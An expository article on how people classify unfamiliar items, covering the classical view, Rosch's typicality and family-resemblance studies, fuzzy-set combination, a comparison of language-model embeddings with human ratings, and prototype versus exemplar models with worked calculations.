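# Prototype and exemplar psychology: how people classify unfamiliar items

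## What it means to classify something new

Prototype theory and exemplar theory are two accounts in cognitive psychology of how people decide what kind of thing they are looking at. Both took shape in the 1970s. Prototype theorists hold that a person carries a summary of what a category's members are mostly like and compares each new item with that summary. Exemplar theorists hold that the person remembers individual members and compares the new item with each of them. Both theories are meant to explain an ordinary ability. No two objects are exactly alike, so almost everything a person names is new to them in some detail.

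Classifying a new object matters because it lets people predict properties they haven't yet observed. Medin and Rips give the example of a flashlight in *Concepts and Categories*, a survey of half a century of this research. Someone who recognises a cylindrical object as a flashlight can infer that it holds batteries and has a switch that will produce a beam of light.

A category is a set of things that go together, such as all flashlights, and a member is any one thing in the set. A concept, in Medin and Rips's usage, is the mental representation that picks the set out. A label is the word or mark that somebody attaches to a member: "flashlight", "edible", or "A" in a laboratory task. Labels do not always match people's sense of what belongs together. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese differ in how they name containers such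 as jars and boxes, but those differences do not predict how they sort the same containers by similarity. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, points out that psychologists also use "concept" for the whole body of information that a person draws on when classifying, which is what experiments on classification mostly try to uncover.

### The classical view

According to the oldest account, which goes back to Aristotle, people classify something new by using a definition of the class. Smith and Medin, in *The Classical View*, a chapter of their book *Categories and Concepts* (1981), divide this account into three assumptions. First, a person has one summary description for the whole class. Second, the features in that description are individually necessary (every member has each of them) and jointly sufficient (anything that has all of them is a member). Third, the definition of a narrower category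 includes the defining features of any wider category that contains it. The definition of a square, for example, includes "closed figure" and "four-sided" because a square is a quadrilateral.

An even number is a whole number that leaves no remainder when divided by two. Seven has the first feature but not the second, so seven is not even. A child who has seen the rule applied only to 2, 4 and 6 can apply it to 798, or to a forty-digit number that nobody has written down before. The new number need not resemble the old ones, because the definition already determines whether it is even.

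A definition also requires more than a feature that all members happen to share. If no bachelor wore a wedding band, every bachelor would be both unmarried and without a band, but only being unmarried would be part of what makes him a bachelor.

Until about 1970, experimental psychologists treated categories as defined by rules. In the typical study, as Medin and Rips describe it, the experimenter invented a category, such as all figures that are both red and striped, and the participant had to discover the rule. Researchers mostly ignored everyday categories or assumed they had the same sort of rules.

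Furniture shows why it was risky to assume that everyday categories have definitions. "Something to sit or lie on" excludes bookcases, and "a movable object that equips a room" includes toasters. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) collected evidence that the difficulty is general. They asked 400 students to list the attributes of individual items from six everyday categories, with 20 items in each. The furniture items ranged from chair and sofa to vase and telephone. In four of the categories, a single attribute applied to all 20 items; in the other two, none did. Three of the four shared attributes also applied to many things outside the category, as "you eat it" applies to much besides fruit, so only one category in six had a common attribute that might help distinguish its members.

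Borderline cases are also a problem for the idea that people classify things by definition. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, ask whether carpets are furniture. People buy them in furniture stores and lay them along with couches and chairs, so it sounds odd to say that carpets are not furniture, but it also sounds odd to say that they are. McCloskey and Glucksberg, in *Natural categories* (1978), found that people agree that chairs are furniture and cucumbers are not, but disagree about bookends. If everyone used the same definition, we would expect a carpet or a bookend to be no harder to classify than a chair.

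Defenders of the classical view have several replies, some of them good. Smith and Medin argue that a person's concept may lack some of the defining features, leaving them unsure how to classify an item. A category may also have both a technical and a common definition. A tomato is technically a fruit because it has seeds, but people eat it as a vegetable. When people list a category's attributes, they may write down the quick cues they use to spot members and leave out the more abstract core, which for clothing might be "intended to be worn by a human". Laurence and Margolis add that a definition can be vague. "A cat that is black" correctly defines "black cat", even though some very dark grey cats are borderline cases.

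Another argument against definitions is that people have looked for them and failed. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein looked for a feature common to all games and found none: solitaire has no opposing players, ring-around-a-rosy has no winner, and professional football may not amuse its players. Smith and Medin accept that the example has force but deny that it is a disproof, because failing to find a definition does not show that none exists. They are right, but the replies still do not produce a definition of furniture that a person could apply to an unfamiliar object. Laurence and Margolis concede that the appeal to vague definitions is hard even to assess in the carpet case, because nobody has a workable definition.

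### Two questions about the same item

Experimenters ask participants two different questions. Participants answer "Is it an X?" with yes or no, and "How good an example of an X is it?" with a rating, often on a scale from 1 to 7. The rating measures what psychologists call typicality.

Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, uses two birds to distinguish typicality from category membership. English speakers judge a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, but hardly anyone doubts that a penguin is a bird. With baldness, membership itself seems to come in degrees, because some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. Philosophers and psychologists call this graded membership and contrast it with categories such as prime number, where every number either belongs or doesn't.

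People can rate some members of a category as better examples than others even when the category has a sharp boundary. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, showed this using categories with exact definitions, such as odd number. Participants judged that membership in these categories was not a matter of degree, but the same people then rated some odd numbers as better examples than others. Graded ratings therefore do not show that a category has a blurred edge, and anyone who wants to show that membership in furniture is graded needs other evidence.

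People who know a category's definition can still misjudge whether an item belongs to it. In *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013), Lupyan found that some educated adults classed 798 as an odd number, and that people made such errors even when they could state the rule in full. A sizeable minority believed that 400 is more even than 798. One natural explanation is that the odd digits in 798 interfere with applying the rule.

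Some theorists go further and treat the two answers as products of two different mental processes. The psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith argued in 1997 that robins and penguins are equal in membership and unequal in typicality, so that one underlying scale of resemblance cannot produce both. Hampton replies that it can. A teacher who marks an essay out of 100 can award a pass and a grade from the same mark, and two students who both pass may have very different grades. He makes the point with a pair of functions. Let x stand for similarity to the category:

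membership = eˣ / (1 + eˣ)  typicality = eˣ

The first function gives 0.98 at x = 4 and 0.9997 at x = 8, so both items are effectively members. The second gives about 55 and about 2,981. Hampton shows that a single scale is possible, which is enough to refute the inference he was attacking. He does not show that one scale works for every category, and he deliberately sets aside cases where beliefs about a thing's hidden nature affect how people classify it.

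### A space with two features

We can describe similarity more exactly by treating each item as a point in a space with one axis for each feature, so that similar items lie close together. Psychologists often build such a space from people's judgments of how alike things are. The example here uses two features that anyone can measure. A learner has seen six labeled vessels and then meets three unlabeled ones.

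| Vessel | Width (cm) | Height (cm) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 9 | cup |
| 2 | 9 | 10 | cup |
| 3 | 7 | 9 | cup |
| 4 | 15 | 6 | bowl |
| 5 | 17 | 7 | bowl |
| 6 | 16 | 5 | bowl |
| New mug | 8 | 10 | ? |
| New dish | 12 | 8 | ? |
| New barrel | 50 | 70 | ? |

The first six are training items, which the learner learns from, and the last three are test items. A simple measure of distance adds the difference in width to the difference in height. By that measure, the mug is 1 cm from the nearest cup and 11 cm from the nearest bowl, so nobody would hesitate to call it a cup. The dish is 5 cm from both the nearest cup and the nearest bowl. The barrel is 101 cm from the nearest cup and 96 cm from the nearest bowl.

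The dish is hard to classify because the training examples near it point to two different categories. It lies within the range of widths and heights the learner has seen, so judging it is interpolation. The barrel lies outside that range on both dimensions, so judging it is extrapolation. It is hard to classify because no training example is near enough to influence the judgment. Engineers who train computer models use a related term, out-of-distribution item, for an input that differs systematically from the training data.

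There is good evidence that responses weaken as a new item becomes less like the familiar one. In a 1956 experiment, Guttman and Kalish taught pigeons that a green light meant food. The birds pecked most at that green, and less the further a colour was from it.

A space like this contains only the features someone chose to include. A solid block of wood 8 cm wide and 10 cm high would occupy the same point as the new mug, though it is not a cup. Distances also change with context. Medin and Shoben (1988) found that people judge grey hair to be more like white hair than black, but grey clouds to be more like black clouds than white. An item can therefore be close to the training items in one respect and far from them in another, and deciding which respect matters takes further knowledge.

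### A program that always gives a label

A neural network classifier is a computer program that calculates a label for an input. The input is a list of numbers, such as a vessel's width and height or the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. The program multiplies these numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple function, repeating these steps through several layers. The last layer produces one score for each label on a list that the designers chose beforehand. The program then converts the scores into shares that add up to one, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. To train the network, the designers run labelled examples through it, measure how far the shares are from the right answer, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error, many thousands of times. The program outputs the label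 with the largest share, so every input gets a label from the list, even if it belongs to none of those categories. Designers can add a label for "none of these", or have the program abstain when the largest share is small, but a large share does not mean that the input resembles the training items.

A very small network for the vessels illustrates this last point. It scores "cup" as height minus width and "bowl" as width minus height, and it labels all six training items correctly. For the new mug the scores are 2 and −2, which gives "cup" a share of 98 per cent. For the barrel they are 20 and −20, which gives "cup" a share of effectively 100 per cent. The barrel gets the higher share because the scores grow with the size of the vessel, and no training item of that size corrected them.

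A learner who went by the nearest example would call the barrel a bowl, because it is 5 cm closer to a bowl than to a cup, at a distance of about 100 cm. The network labels it a cup. Most people would correctly say that it is neither. Yet the learner, the network and these people all label the six vessels in the table the same way, so those labels cannot show which way of classifying the barrel is correct. This leaves open what determines the right label for a new item when the examples do not.

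## Rating birds, fruit and furniture: typicality and graded membership

One way to label a new item is to ask which category's best examples it most resembles. This works only if people agree about which examples are best. In the early 1970s, Eleanor Rosch, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, began testing whether they do.

### Rosch's ratings

In 1973 Rosch asked people to rate six items from each of eight categories by how well each fitted their idea or image of the category's name. They rated a robin as a good example of a bird and a bat as a poor one. Because she had used only six items per category and had picked them to cover a wide range, she repeated the exercise on a larger scale.

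Rosch (1975), in *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, used ten categories of common, picturable things, each with 50 to 60 items: fruit, bird, vehicle, vegetable, sport, tool, toy, furniture, weapon and clothing. The raters were 209 students, all native speakers of English, who used a 7-point scale on which 1 meant a very good example of the category. The instructions gave the example that a retriever is a very "doggy" dog and a Pekinese is less so, even for someone who would rather own a Pekinese.

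Here are the highest- and lowest-ranked items in four of the categories, from the 20 items per category that Rosch and Mervis later studied.

| Category | Three best examples | Three worst examples |
|---|---|---|
| Furniture | chair, sofa, table | closet, vase, telephone |
| Fruit | orange, apple, banana | coconut, tomato, olive |
| Vehicle | car, truck, bus | skates, wheelbarrow, elevator |
| Weapon | gun, knife, sword | words, foot, screwdriver |

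The rankings were very stable. When Rosch split the raters into two random halves, their average ratings correlated at 0.97 or higher (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). Students from the east and west coasts of the United States agreed almost as well. In nine of the ten categories, 95 per cent of raters gave the top item a rating of 1.

These correlations are between averages, though, and averages hide a lot of disagreement. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou reported in 1987 that the ratings of two individuals correlate, on average, at only 0.3 to 0.6. The two findings are compatible. If two people's ratings correlate at r on average, the averages of two groups of k people should correlate at about

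kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If two people's ratings correlate at 0.3 on average, the mean ratings of two groups of 104 people should correlate at about 0.98. Rosch's figures are therefore good evidence that the population has a stable ranking, but much weaker evidence that each person has the same ranking in mind.

The bottom of the scale is also ambiguous. The instructions told raters to give a 7 to an item that fits the category very poorly "or is not a member at all", so someone who gave a telephone a 7 may have meant either that it is a poor example of furniture or that it isn't furniture.

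### What the ratings predict

In Rosch's 1973 ratings, the better an example of its category an item was, the faster people judged sentences of the form "A robin is a bird" about it. Lance Rips, Edward Shoben and Edward Smith confirmed and extended the result the same year. When people list as many birds as they can, they name typical ones earlier and more often than atypical ones.

The ranking also seems to affect what a category's name brings to mind. Rosch showed people two patches of colour and timed how quickly they judged whether the patches were the same. Naming the colour beforehand made them quicker to match two identical patches that were good examples of it, and slower if the patches were poor examples. She found a very similar pattern with everyday categories, at least when people were judging whether two items belonged to the same category. Apparently the name "red" prepares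 people to see a good red, which slows them down when they see an orangish one.

How often people see an item has some effect on how typical they find it, but it can't be the main explanation. A textbook chapter, *Nature of Categories*, points out that someone may see both rugs and tables every day and still find a table a much more typical piece of furniture. Among the 20 furniture items, a table ranked third for typicality and a rug thirteenth.

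### Family resemblance

Rosch and Mervis suggested instead that an item is typical to the extent that it shares attributes with other members of its category and lacks the attributes of other categories. They called this family resemblance, a term they took from Wittgenstein. If four items have the attributes AB, BC, CD and DE, each shares an attribute with at least one other, but no attribute is common to all four.

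To measure family resemblance, they used attribute lists written by 400 students. Each student saw one item from each category and had a minute and a half per item, and 20 students listed attributes for each item. Two judges then removed attributes that were clearly false of an item and added any listed for another member of its category that were clearly true of it too.

Each attribute's weight is the number of items in the category that have it. An item's score is the sum of the weights of its attributes. Here is the calculation for four invented birds.

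| Bird | Attributes, with weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | flies (3), small (3), sings (2), nests in trees (2) | 10 |
| B | flies (3), small (3), sings (2), eats seeds (1) | 9 |
| C | flies (3), nests in trees (2), eats carrion (1), bald head (1) | 7 |
| D | small (3), swims (1), eats fish (1), black and white (1) | 6 |

No attribute belongs to all four birds, and C and D have nothing in common. Every bird has four attributes, so A scores highest only because more of the other birds share its attributes. The real items followed much the same pattern. Typical and atypical items had about the same number of attributes, but other members shared fewer of the atypical items' attributes.

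Rosch and Mervis ranked the 20 items in each category by score and by typicality. As the hypothesis predicted, the two rankings correlated strongly, from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. The scoring method arbitrarily treats the step from one item to two as equal to the step from 18 to 19, so they recalculated everything with the natural logarithm of each weight, and the correlations hardly changed.

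The lists also help explain why the classical view is so attractive. Rosch and Mervis noticed that people who heard about the results still insisted that the members of a category must have many attributes in common. The five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical shared two. For fruit the numbers were 16 and zero. Someone who hears "fruit" and thinks of oranges and apples will find many shared attributes, and may well assume that olives have them too.

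Rosch and Mervis used pictures of chairs and cars to test whether less typical items share more attributes with other categories. They counted how many of each picture's attributes also appeared in the lists for objects in similar categories, such as stools and sofas for chairs, or trucks and buses for cars. People had rated pictures with more of these shared attributes as less typical, with correlations of −0.67 for chairs and −0.86 for cars.

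### Strings of letters

These findings are correlational. People have known chairs and oranges since childhood, and items that share many attributes may also differ from the rest in many other ways. To test whether shared attributes cause typicality, Rosch and Mervis made categories out of letters so that they could control the attributes.

One category consisted of the strings JXPHM, XPHMQ, PHMQB, HMQBL, MQBLF and QBLFS, scored the same way as the birds. M and Q each occur in five strings and J and S in only one, so the two middle strings score 21 each and the two end strings 15 each. Participants saw the letters of each string in scrambled order, so they could not rely on the sliding pattern. Thirty students learned to sort strings into two categories by pressing one of two keys, with feedback after each answer. Some students learned categories in which every string had the same score.

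While learning categories like the one above, students made an average of 2.8 errors on the highest-scoring strings and 5.5 on the lowest. After practice, they identified the highest-scoring strings in 560 milliseconds and the lowest in 692. They also ranked the high-scoring strings as better examples. Where all the strings had equal scores, none of these differences was significant.

Rosch and Mervis then paired the equal-scoring categories with a rival category that used some of the same letters. This time, a new group of students made 7.1 errors on the strings that overlapped least with the rival and 12.6 on those that overlapped most, and ranked the overlapping strings as worse examples. Only the rival category had changed, so how typical an item seems depends partly on what people have to tell it apart from.

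These experiments are small, but they support the causal claim that sharing attributes makes an item easier to learn, quicker to identify and more typical. They do not show what the learner stores. A student who remembered a summary of the category would find the middle strings easy, and so would a student who remembered all six strings individually, because the middle strings resemble more of the others. Rosch and Mervis called family resemblance a description of categories, not a theory of mental processing. The students also classified only strings they had already studied, so we cannot tell from the results how they would have classified a new one.

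### From typicality to graded membership

One might infer from these results that categories have no definitions, at least in people's minds, and that their members belong to them in different degrees. The argument is that if a category had a definition, everything that satisfied it would belong fully and equally, but people reliably treat some members as better than others, both in ratings and in timed classification. Rosch described colours further from the best example as having a "decreasing degree of membership".

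The graded ratings of odd numbers count against this argument. Armstrong and colleagues also repeated Rosch's timing experiment with everyday categories (sport, vehicle, fruit and vegetable) and well-defined ones (odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure). People confirmed that an item belonged to a well-defined category faster when it was a good example, so their response times don't support the argument either.

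The first step wrongly assumes that people who have a definition will treat everything that satisfies it alike. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that a concept might have two parts, a core that settles membership and a separate procedure for identifying members quickly, and that typicality ratings would reflect the quick procedure. They did not think this solved everything, since they also argued that lists of features are too limited to describe mental categories in general.

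Typicality alone therefore can't settle whether furniture has a blurred boundary. Hampton's *Concepts as Prototypes* lists four signs that a category has a prototype structure, of which typicality is one. The others are that some items are borderline even for people who know all about them, that people describe the category with attributes that not all its members have, and that people cannot state a rule for membership. Odd numbers clearly lack two of these, since no whole number is borderline and most adults can state the rule. Furniture seems to have all four, and people's disagreement about bookends is much better evidence of a blurred boundary than a vase's low typicality rating.

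Even finding all four signs would not prove that people store prototypes in their minds. Hampton notes that Rosch warned against that inference in 1978 and doubted that people represent concepts that way.

### The pet fish

If membership comes in degrees, people need a way to combine the degrees, because they often combine categories. The best-known proposal is fuzzy set theory, which Lotfi Zadeh published in 1965. It gives every item a degree of membership in each category, between 0 and 1. The degree to which something is both an X and a Y is the smaller of its two degrees. If a man is tall to degree 0.8 and bald to degree 0.3, he is a tall bald man to degree 0.3.

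Osherson and Smith argued in 1981 that an item's typicality in a combined category cannot be the smaller of its typicality scores in the two component categories. A guppy is not much like typical pets, such as cats and dogs, or typical fish, such as cod and trout. If it scores 0.3 as a pet and 0.6 as a fish, the rule gives it 0.3 as a pet fish. But a guppy is an excellent example of a pet fish, better than it is of either a pet or a fish, so its score should be higher than both. Osherson and Smith relied on their own intuitions about the guppy, though it is hard to disagree with them.

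The rule goes wrong even with a single category. If a tomato is a fruit to degree 0.5, it is also not a fruit to degree 0.5, so the rule makes it "a fruit and not a fruit" to degree 0.5. That should surely be zero, because the tomato falls on one side of the line wherever we draw it. Kamp and Partee (1995), in *Prototype theory and compositionality*, argue that many of the problems Osherson and Smith raised come from fuzzy set theory, and that most of them disappear without it.

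Some of the trouble also comes from treating typicality as membership. A guppy in a child's bedroom is definitely a pet, a fish and a pet fish. If its degree of membership in all three categories is 1, the rule gives the correct answer. The rule fails only when we use typicality ratings instead, and, as with the odd numbers, those can vary while membership stays the same.

That still leaves the question of why a guppy is such a good example of a pet fish. Hampton (2007) concedes that fuzzy logic has done little to explain how people reason about vague categories. People may instead combine the two old prototypes into a new one and then compare the guppy with that. Pets typically have fur and live in the house, while fish typically have scales and live in rivers or the sea. The combined prototype is an animal that has scales and lives in the house, so a guppy matches it well but a dog or a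 cod doesn't.

This is a good reply, but it needs more than the two original prototypes, including some way to decide which attributes to keep. People also know that pet fish tend to be small and brightly coloured, which is true of neither typical pets nor typical fish, so they must have learned it from pet fish or worked it out from other things they know. Osherson and Smith's side seems to have accepted a similar compromise. *Combining Prototypes*, a later paper that models adjective-noun phrases, covers only combinations that have prototypes, and it treats a prototype as just part of a concept.

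### Language models and the same ratings

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) used the old ratings to test language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn by predicting words in very large amounts of text. They digitised Rosch's ratings from 1973 and 1975 and McCloskey and Glucksberg's from 1978, which together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. They compared these with more than 40 models, including the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The largest model had 72 billion parameters, or adjustable weights.

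Shani and colleagues measured distances between the models' embeddings of words instead of asking the models for ratings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that locates a word as a point, as width and height did for each vessel, but in far more dimensions. The researchers left out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because they could not get those models' embeddings.

They first grouped the points with k-means, a standard procedure that places each point with the nearest cluster centre, using as many clusters as there were human categories. They then scored how well the clusters matched the human categories, with 0 being the overlap expected by chance and 1 a perfect match. Every model scored above chance. The average was about 0.45 for the embeddings that a model starts from, and about 0.55 at the best of its later layers, where the numbers also reflect the surrounding words. Larger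 models didn't do much better. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, as well as or better than models a hundred times larger.

The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item was to its category's name and correlated the result with the human ratings. If a model matches human judgments, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. BERT's correlation was 0.38, and most of the models trained to predict the next word, as chatbots are, were below 0.15. The layers that were best at separating categories were worse at typicality than the starting embeddings.

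The models' spaces have roughly the right clusters, but typical members are not reliably the ones closest to the category's name. Spaces built from people's judgments are different. Rosch and Mervis had 15 students per category judge how similar items were and built a space from the judgments. The items with the highest family resemblance lay nearest the centre, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.95.

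Shani and colleagues draw a bigger conclusion, that models compress information efficiently at the expense of meaning, while human categories are "inefficient" but richer. The evidence for this is weaker. Their efficiency score, where lower is better, adds the number of bits that a grouping preserves about each item to the average squared distance between items and the centre of their group. K-means is designed to make those squared distances small, so the clusters it finds in a model's own space have a large advantage over categories that people formed for other purposes, and it is unsurprising that the human categories scored worse.

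A narrower limitation of the typicality result is that Rosch instructed people to rate items, whereas Shani and colleagues measured a distance that a model may not use when it answers a question. A closer comparison would give a model Rosch's instructions and correlate its ratings with her students' ratings. It would also need some items without published ratings, because textbooks have reprinted Rosch's rankings for decades and a model may have seen them in training.

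## Dot patterns and four-feature figures: prototype against exemplar models

Rosch and Mervis's experiments with letter strings did not show what a learner stores. Michael Posner and Steven Keele, two psychologists at the University of Oregon, had already tested people on new items. They used patterns that no participant could have seen before the experiment, so they knew exactly which examples each person had learned from.

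### Nine dots

For their 1968 paper *On the Genesis of Abstract Ideas*, Posner and Keele built each category from a prototype, a pattern of nine dots placed at random on an invisible 30-by-30 grid. They produced the members by shifting each dot according to a statistical rule that set how far the dots tended to move. After small shifts, a member is plainly a copy of the prototype, but after large ones, two members of the same category may look quite unlike each other.

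Participants learned from the shifted patterns only. They guessed which category each one belonged to, heard whether they were right, and continued until they could sort them. They were then tested on the practised patterns, new distortions, and the prototypes.

Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, summarise a decade of experiments of this kind. People classified the prototypes, which they had never seen, almost as quickly and accurately as the patterns they had practised, and they did better on both than on other new patterns. Posner and Keele (1970) tested people again after a week and found that they had forgotten a good deal about the practised patterns but much less about the prototypes.

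Until the late 1970s, most researchers took these results to mean that people average the patterns as they learn them. Random shifts tend to cancel out, so the average of several distortions lies close to the prototype, and someone who had stored the average would find the prototype familiar. Averaging would also explain the results after a week's delay, if people store both the average and the individual patterns and forget the individual patterns faster.

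### Comparing an item with an average

Stephen Reed turned this idea into a formal model in 1972. The learner stores one point for each category, its prototype, and compares a new item with each prototype, feature by feature:

d(i, P) = w₁|x₁ − p₁| + w₂|x₂ − p₂| + …

Here i is the new item and P is the prototype. The x's are the item's values on each feature, the p's are the prototype's, and the vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. Each w is an attention weight, which is how heavily the learner relies on that feature. The learner picks the category whose prototype is at the smaller distance d from the item.

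For the cups in the first section's table, the prototype is 8 cm wide and 9.3 cm high, and for the bowls it is 16 cm wide and 6 cm high. The new dish is 12 cm wide and 8 cm high. With both weights set to 1, it is 5.3 cm from the cup prototype and 6 cm from the bowl prototype, so the prototype model labels it a cup. Going by the nearest single example gave a tie. The prototype model also gives a tie if the learner pays attention only to width, because 12 is halfway between 8 and 16.

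For features that vary in kind rather than amount, the prototype has the most common value. Medin and Schaffer point out that people who have seen red figures and blue figures do not behave as if they had seen purple ones.

### Comparing an item with every remembered case

In Medin and Schaffer's context model, a version of exemplar theory, a new item brings to mind the stored cases that resemble it, and the person gives it those cases' label. The model does not require perfect memory, since someone who suspects that colour is what matters may store very little about shape.

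They coded each figure as four digits, one for each of four two-valued features. If the features are colour, form, size and number, 1001 might be a single small red circle and 0110 two large blue triangles. The model compares two figures one feature at a time. A match scores 1, and a mismatch scores a number between 0 and 1 that is set separately for each feature. The model multiplies the four scores to get the overall similarity.

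When similarities on each feature are multiplied instead of added, one severe mismatch can bring the total close to zero, however well everything else matches. A mannequin matches a human being in shape, size and clothing, but if its similarity on "alive" is close to zero, so is the product, and nobody counts it as human. Multiplying also makes very similar stored cases count far more than moderately similar ones. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2, an item that differs on one feature from one stored case and on three from another has a total similarity of 0.2 + 0.008 = 0.208. An item that differs on two features from both has a total of 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, although each item has four mismatches in all.

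Robert Nosofsky extended the model in 1986 so that it could handle features with any number of values, such as size or brightness. His version, the generalized context model, has three steps. The first is a distance between the new item i and a stored exemplar j:

d(i, j) = c × (w₁|xᵢ₁ − xⱼ₁|ʳ + w₂|xᵢ₂ − xⱼ₂|ʳ + …)^(1/r)

The x's are again feature values, and the attention weights w add up to 1, so more attention to one feature means less to the others. The exponent r sets the kind of distance. With r = 1 the differences add, as they did for the vessels, and with r = 2 the formula gives straight-line distance. According to Wills, in *Models of Categorization*, modellers usually take r = 1 for features that people can easily attend to separately, and r = 2 for features that they can't, such as hue and saturation. The symbol c is sensitivity. A large c stretches the whole space, so that even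 similar items are far apart, as they might be for someone who remembers them distinctly.

The second step turns distance into similarity:

s(i, j) = e^(−d(i, j))

An identical item has distance 0 and similarity 1. Similarity falls to 0.37 at distance 1 and 0.14 at distance 2. Nosofsky took this curve from Roger Shepard, who had found in many sets of data that the tendency to treat a new thing like a familiar one falls off roughly exponentially with distance. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* explains that combining the exponential with r = 1 gives back Medin and Schaffer's multiplication rule, because e^(−(a + b)) equals e^(−a) × e^(−b).

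The third step is the choice rule. For a choice between categories A and B:

P(A | i) = b(A) × S(i, A) / (b(A) × S(i, A) + b(B) × S(i, B))

P(A | i) is the probability that the person calls item i an A. S(i, A) is the summed similarity, the total of i's similarities to all the stored members of A, and S(i, B) is the same for B. The b's account for any bias towards one answer regardless of the item, and are equal in the examples below.

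To get a prototype model of the same form, we replace the sums with a single term for each category, the similarity of the item to that category's prototype:

P(A | i) = e^(−d(i, P(A))) / (e^(−d(i, P(A))) + e^(−d(i, P(B))))

The neural network in the first section turned its scores into shares in the same way, but here the scores are negative distances. The two models now differ only in what they assume the person has stored.

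### Five against four

In most experiments, prototype and exemplar models predict nearly the same answers. The prototype sits in the middle of its category, so it has more close neighbours among the stored cases than almost any other item, and a person who remembers only those cases will classify it well. To distinguish the models, Medin and Schaffer needed items for which closeness to the prototype and closeness to individual cases predicted different answers. Their best-known set has five members in category A and four in B. Psychologists have used it often since and call it the five-four task.

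On each feature, most members of A have a 1, so the A prototype is 1111. The B prototype is 0000, with the second feature set to 0 by convention because B's members split evenly on it. Here are the probabilities of the correct label under each model, with a similarity of 0.2 for each mismatch. In Nosofsky's notation, that means four equal weights of 0.25 and a sensitivity of about 6.4.

| Item | Category | Prototype model | Exemplar model |
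|---|---|---|---|
| 1110 | A | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| 1010 | A | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 1011 | A | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 1101 | A | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| 0111 | A | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| 1100 | B | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0110 | B | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0001 | B | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 0000 | B | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The first two rows show the disagreement. Item 1110 shares three of its four features with the A prototype and one with the B prototype, so its similarities to them are 0.2 and 0.008, and A's share of the total is 0.2 / 0.208 = 0.96. Item 1010 shares two features with each prototype, so the prototype model favors neither category.

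For the exemplar model, we compare each item with all nine stored cases. Item 1110 matches itself (1), differs from 1010 on one feature (0.2) and differs from the other three members of A on two (0.04 each), for a sum of 1.32. In category B, it differs from 1100 and 0110 on one feature each, from 0000 on three and from 0001 on all four, so the sum is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.008 + 0.0016 = 0.41. The probability of A is 1.32 / 1.73 = 0.76. For item 1010, the sum for A is 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.008 + 0.008 = 1.42, and the sum for B is 0.13 because every member of B differs from it on at least two features. The probability of A is therefore 0.92.

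People learned 1010 more easily than 1110, as the exemplar model predicts. The prototype model can't predict this result with any set of attention weights. The two items differ only on the second feature, where 1110 has the value typical of A, so the model always predicts that 1110 will be at least as easy to learn as 1010.

The exemplar model's predictions depend on its attention weights. If the learner concentrates on the first and third features, so that a mismatch on either multiplies similarity by 0.1 and a mismatch on either of the other two by 0.5, the probability of placing 1110 in A rises from 0.76 to 0.90. This is because the two members of B most similar to 1110 each differ from it only on the first or third feature. The probability for 1101 drops from 0.82 to 0.66 because its third feature has the value more common in B.

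Medin and Schaffer had used the same logic in their first experiment, with three figures in each category. The prototypes, 1111 and 0000, were among the figures. The exemplar model predicted that 0000 would be easier to classify, because it had a close neighbour in its own category, whereas 1111 had one in the other category. They report that the context model consistently explained the results better across four experiments with geometric forms and drawings of faces. But the comparison between 1010 and 1110 is a narrow basis for a general claim about how people store categories, because it rests on two of nine items, which participants had seen repeatedly.

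### Forgetting, with no prototype in memory

Exemplar theorists also needed to explain why people forget the prototype more slowly than the patterns they practised. Medin and Schaffer proposed that forgetting makes stored cases less distinct from one another, which raises the similarity for a mismatch in their model. Suppose that, for the five-four items, a mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.1 right after training and by 0.4 a week later. The model's probability of the correct label then falls from 0.97 to 0.78 for the practised item 1010, but only from 0.95 to 0.81 for the unseen prototype, 1111.

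The practised item starts ahead of the prototype and ends up behind it, even though the person in this calculation has stored no prototype. A practised item does well at first because it matches its own copy in memory, but much of that advantage disappears as memory blurs. The prototype had no stored copy, and it still resembles several stored items in its own category. Prototype and exemplar theories therefore both predict a slower loss for the prototype, which had looked like the best evidence for an averaged memory.

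### Early and late in training

By the 1990s most researchers in the area favoured exemplar models. J. David Smith and John Paul Minda, then at the State University of New York at Buffalo, suspected that the experiments were biased towards these models. The categories had only about four items each, and members of the same category were hardly more alike than members of different ones. Researchers also tended to fit their models to people's answers at the end of long training. By then, people had seen the same nine figures dozens of times and may have memorised them.

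Smith and Minda (1998), in *Prototypes in the Mist*, made larger categories out of nonsense words such as "gafuzi" and "wysero". Each word had six letters, with two possible letters in each position, and each category had seven words. For half of the students, every word shared most of its letters with its own category's prototype. For the other half, each category contained an exception, a word that shared five letters with the other category's prototype. The 32 students in the first experiment classified each of the 14 words 28 times, hearing a whoop after a right answer and a buzz after a wrong one. Smith and Minda fitted both models to each student separately, in successive blocks of 56 trials, and measured misfit as the sum of the squared differences between predicted and observed proportions.

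The prototype model fitted better than the exemplar model over the first three blocks. Its misfit was 0.49, against 0.54 for the exemplar model, on the categories with exceptions, and 0.46 against 0.54 on the others. To check how large these gaps could be, Smith and Minda simulated 500 learners who used only prototypes. The prototype model's advantage on the simulated answers was 0.07, about the same as for the real students.

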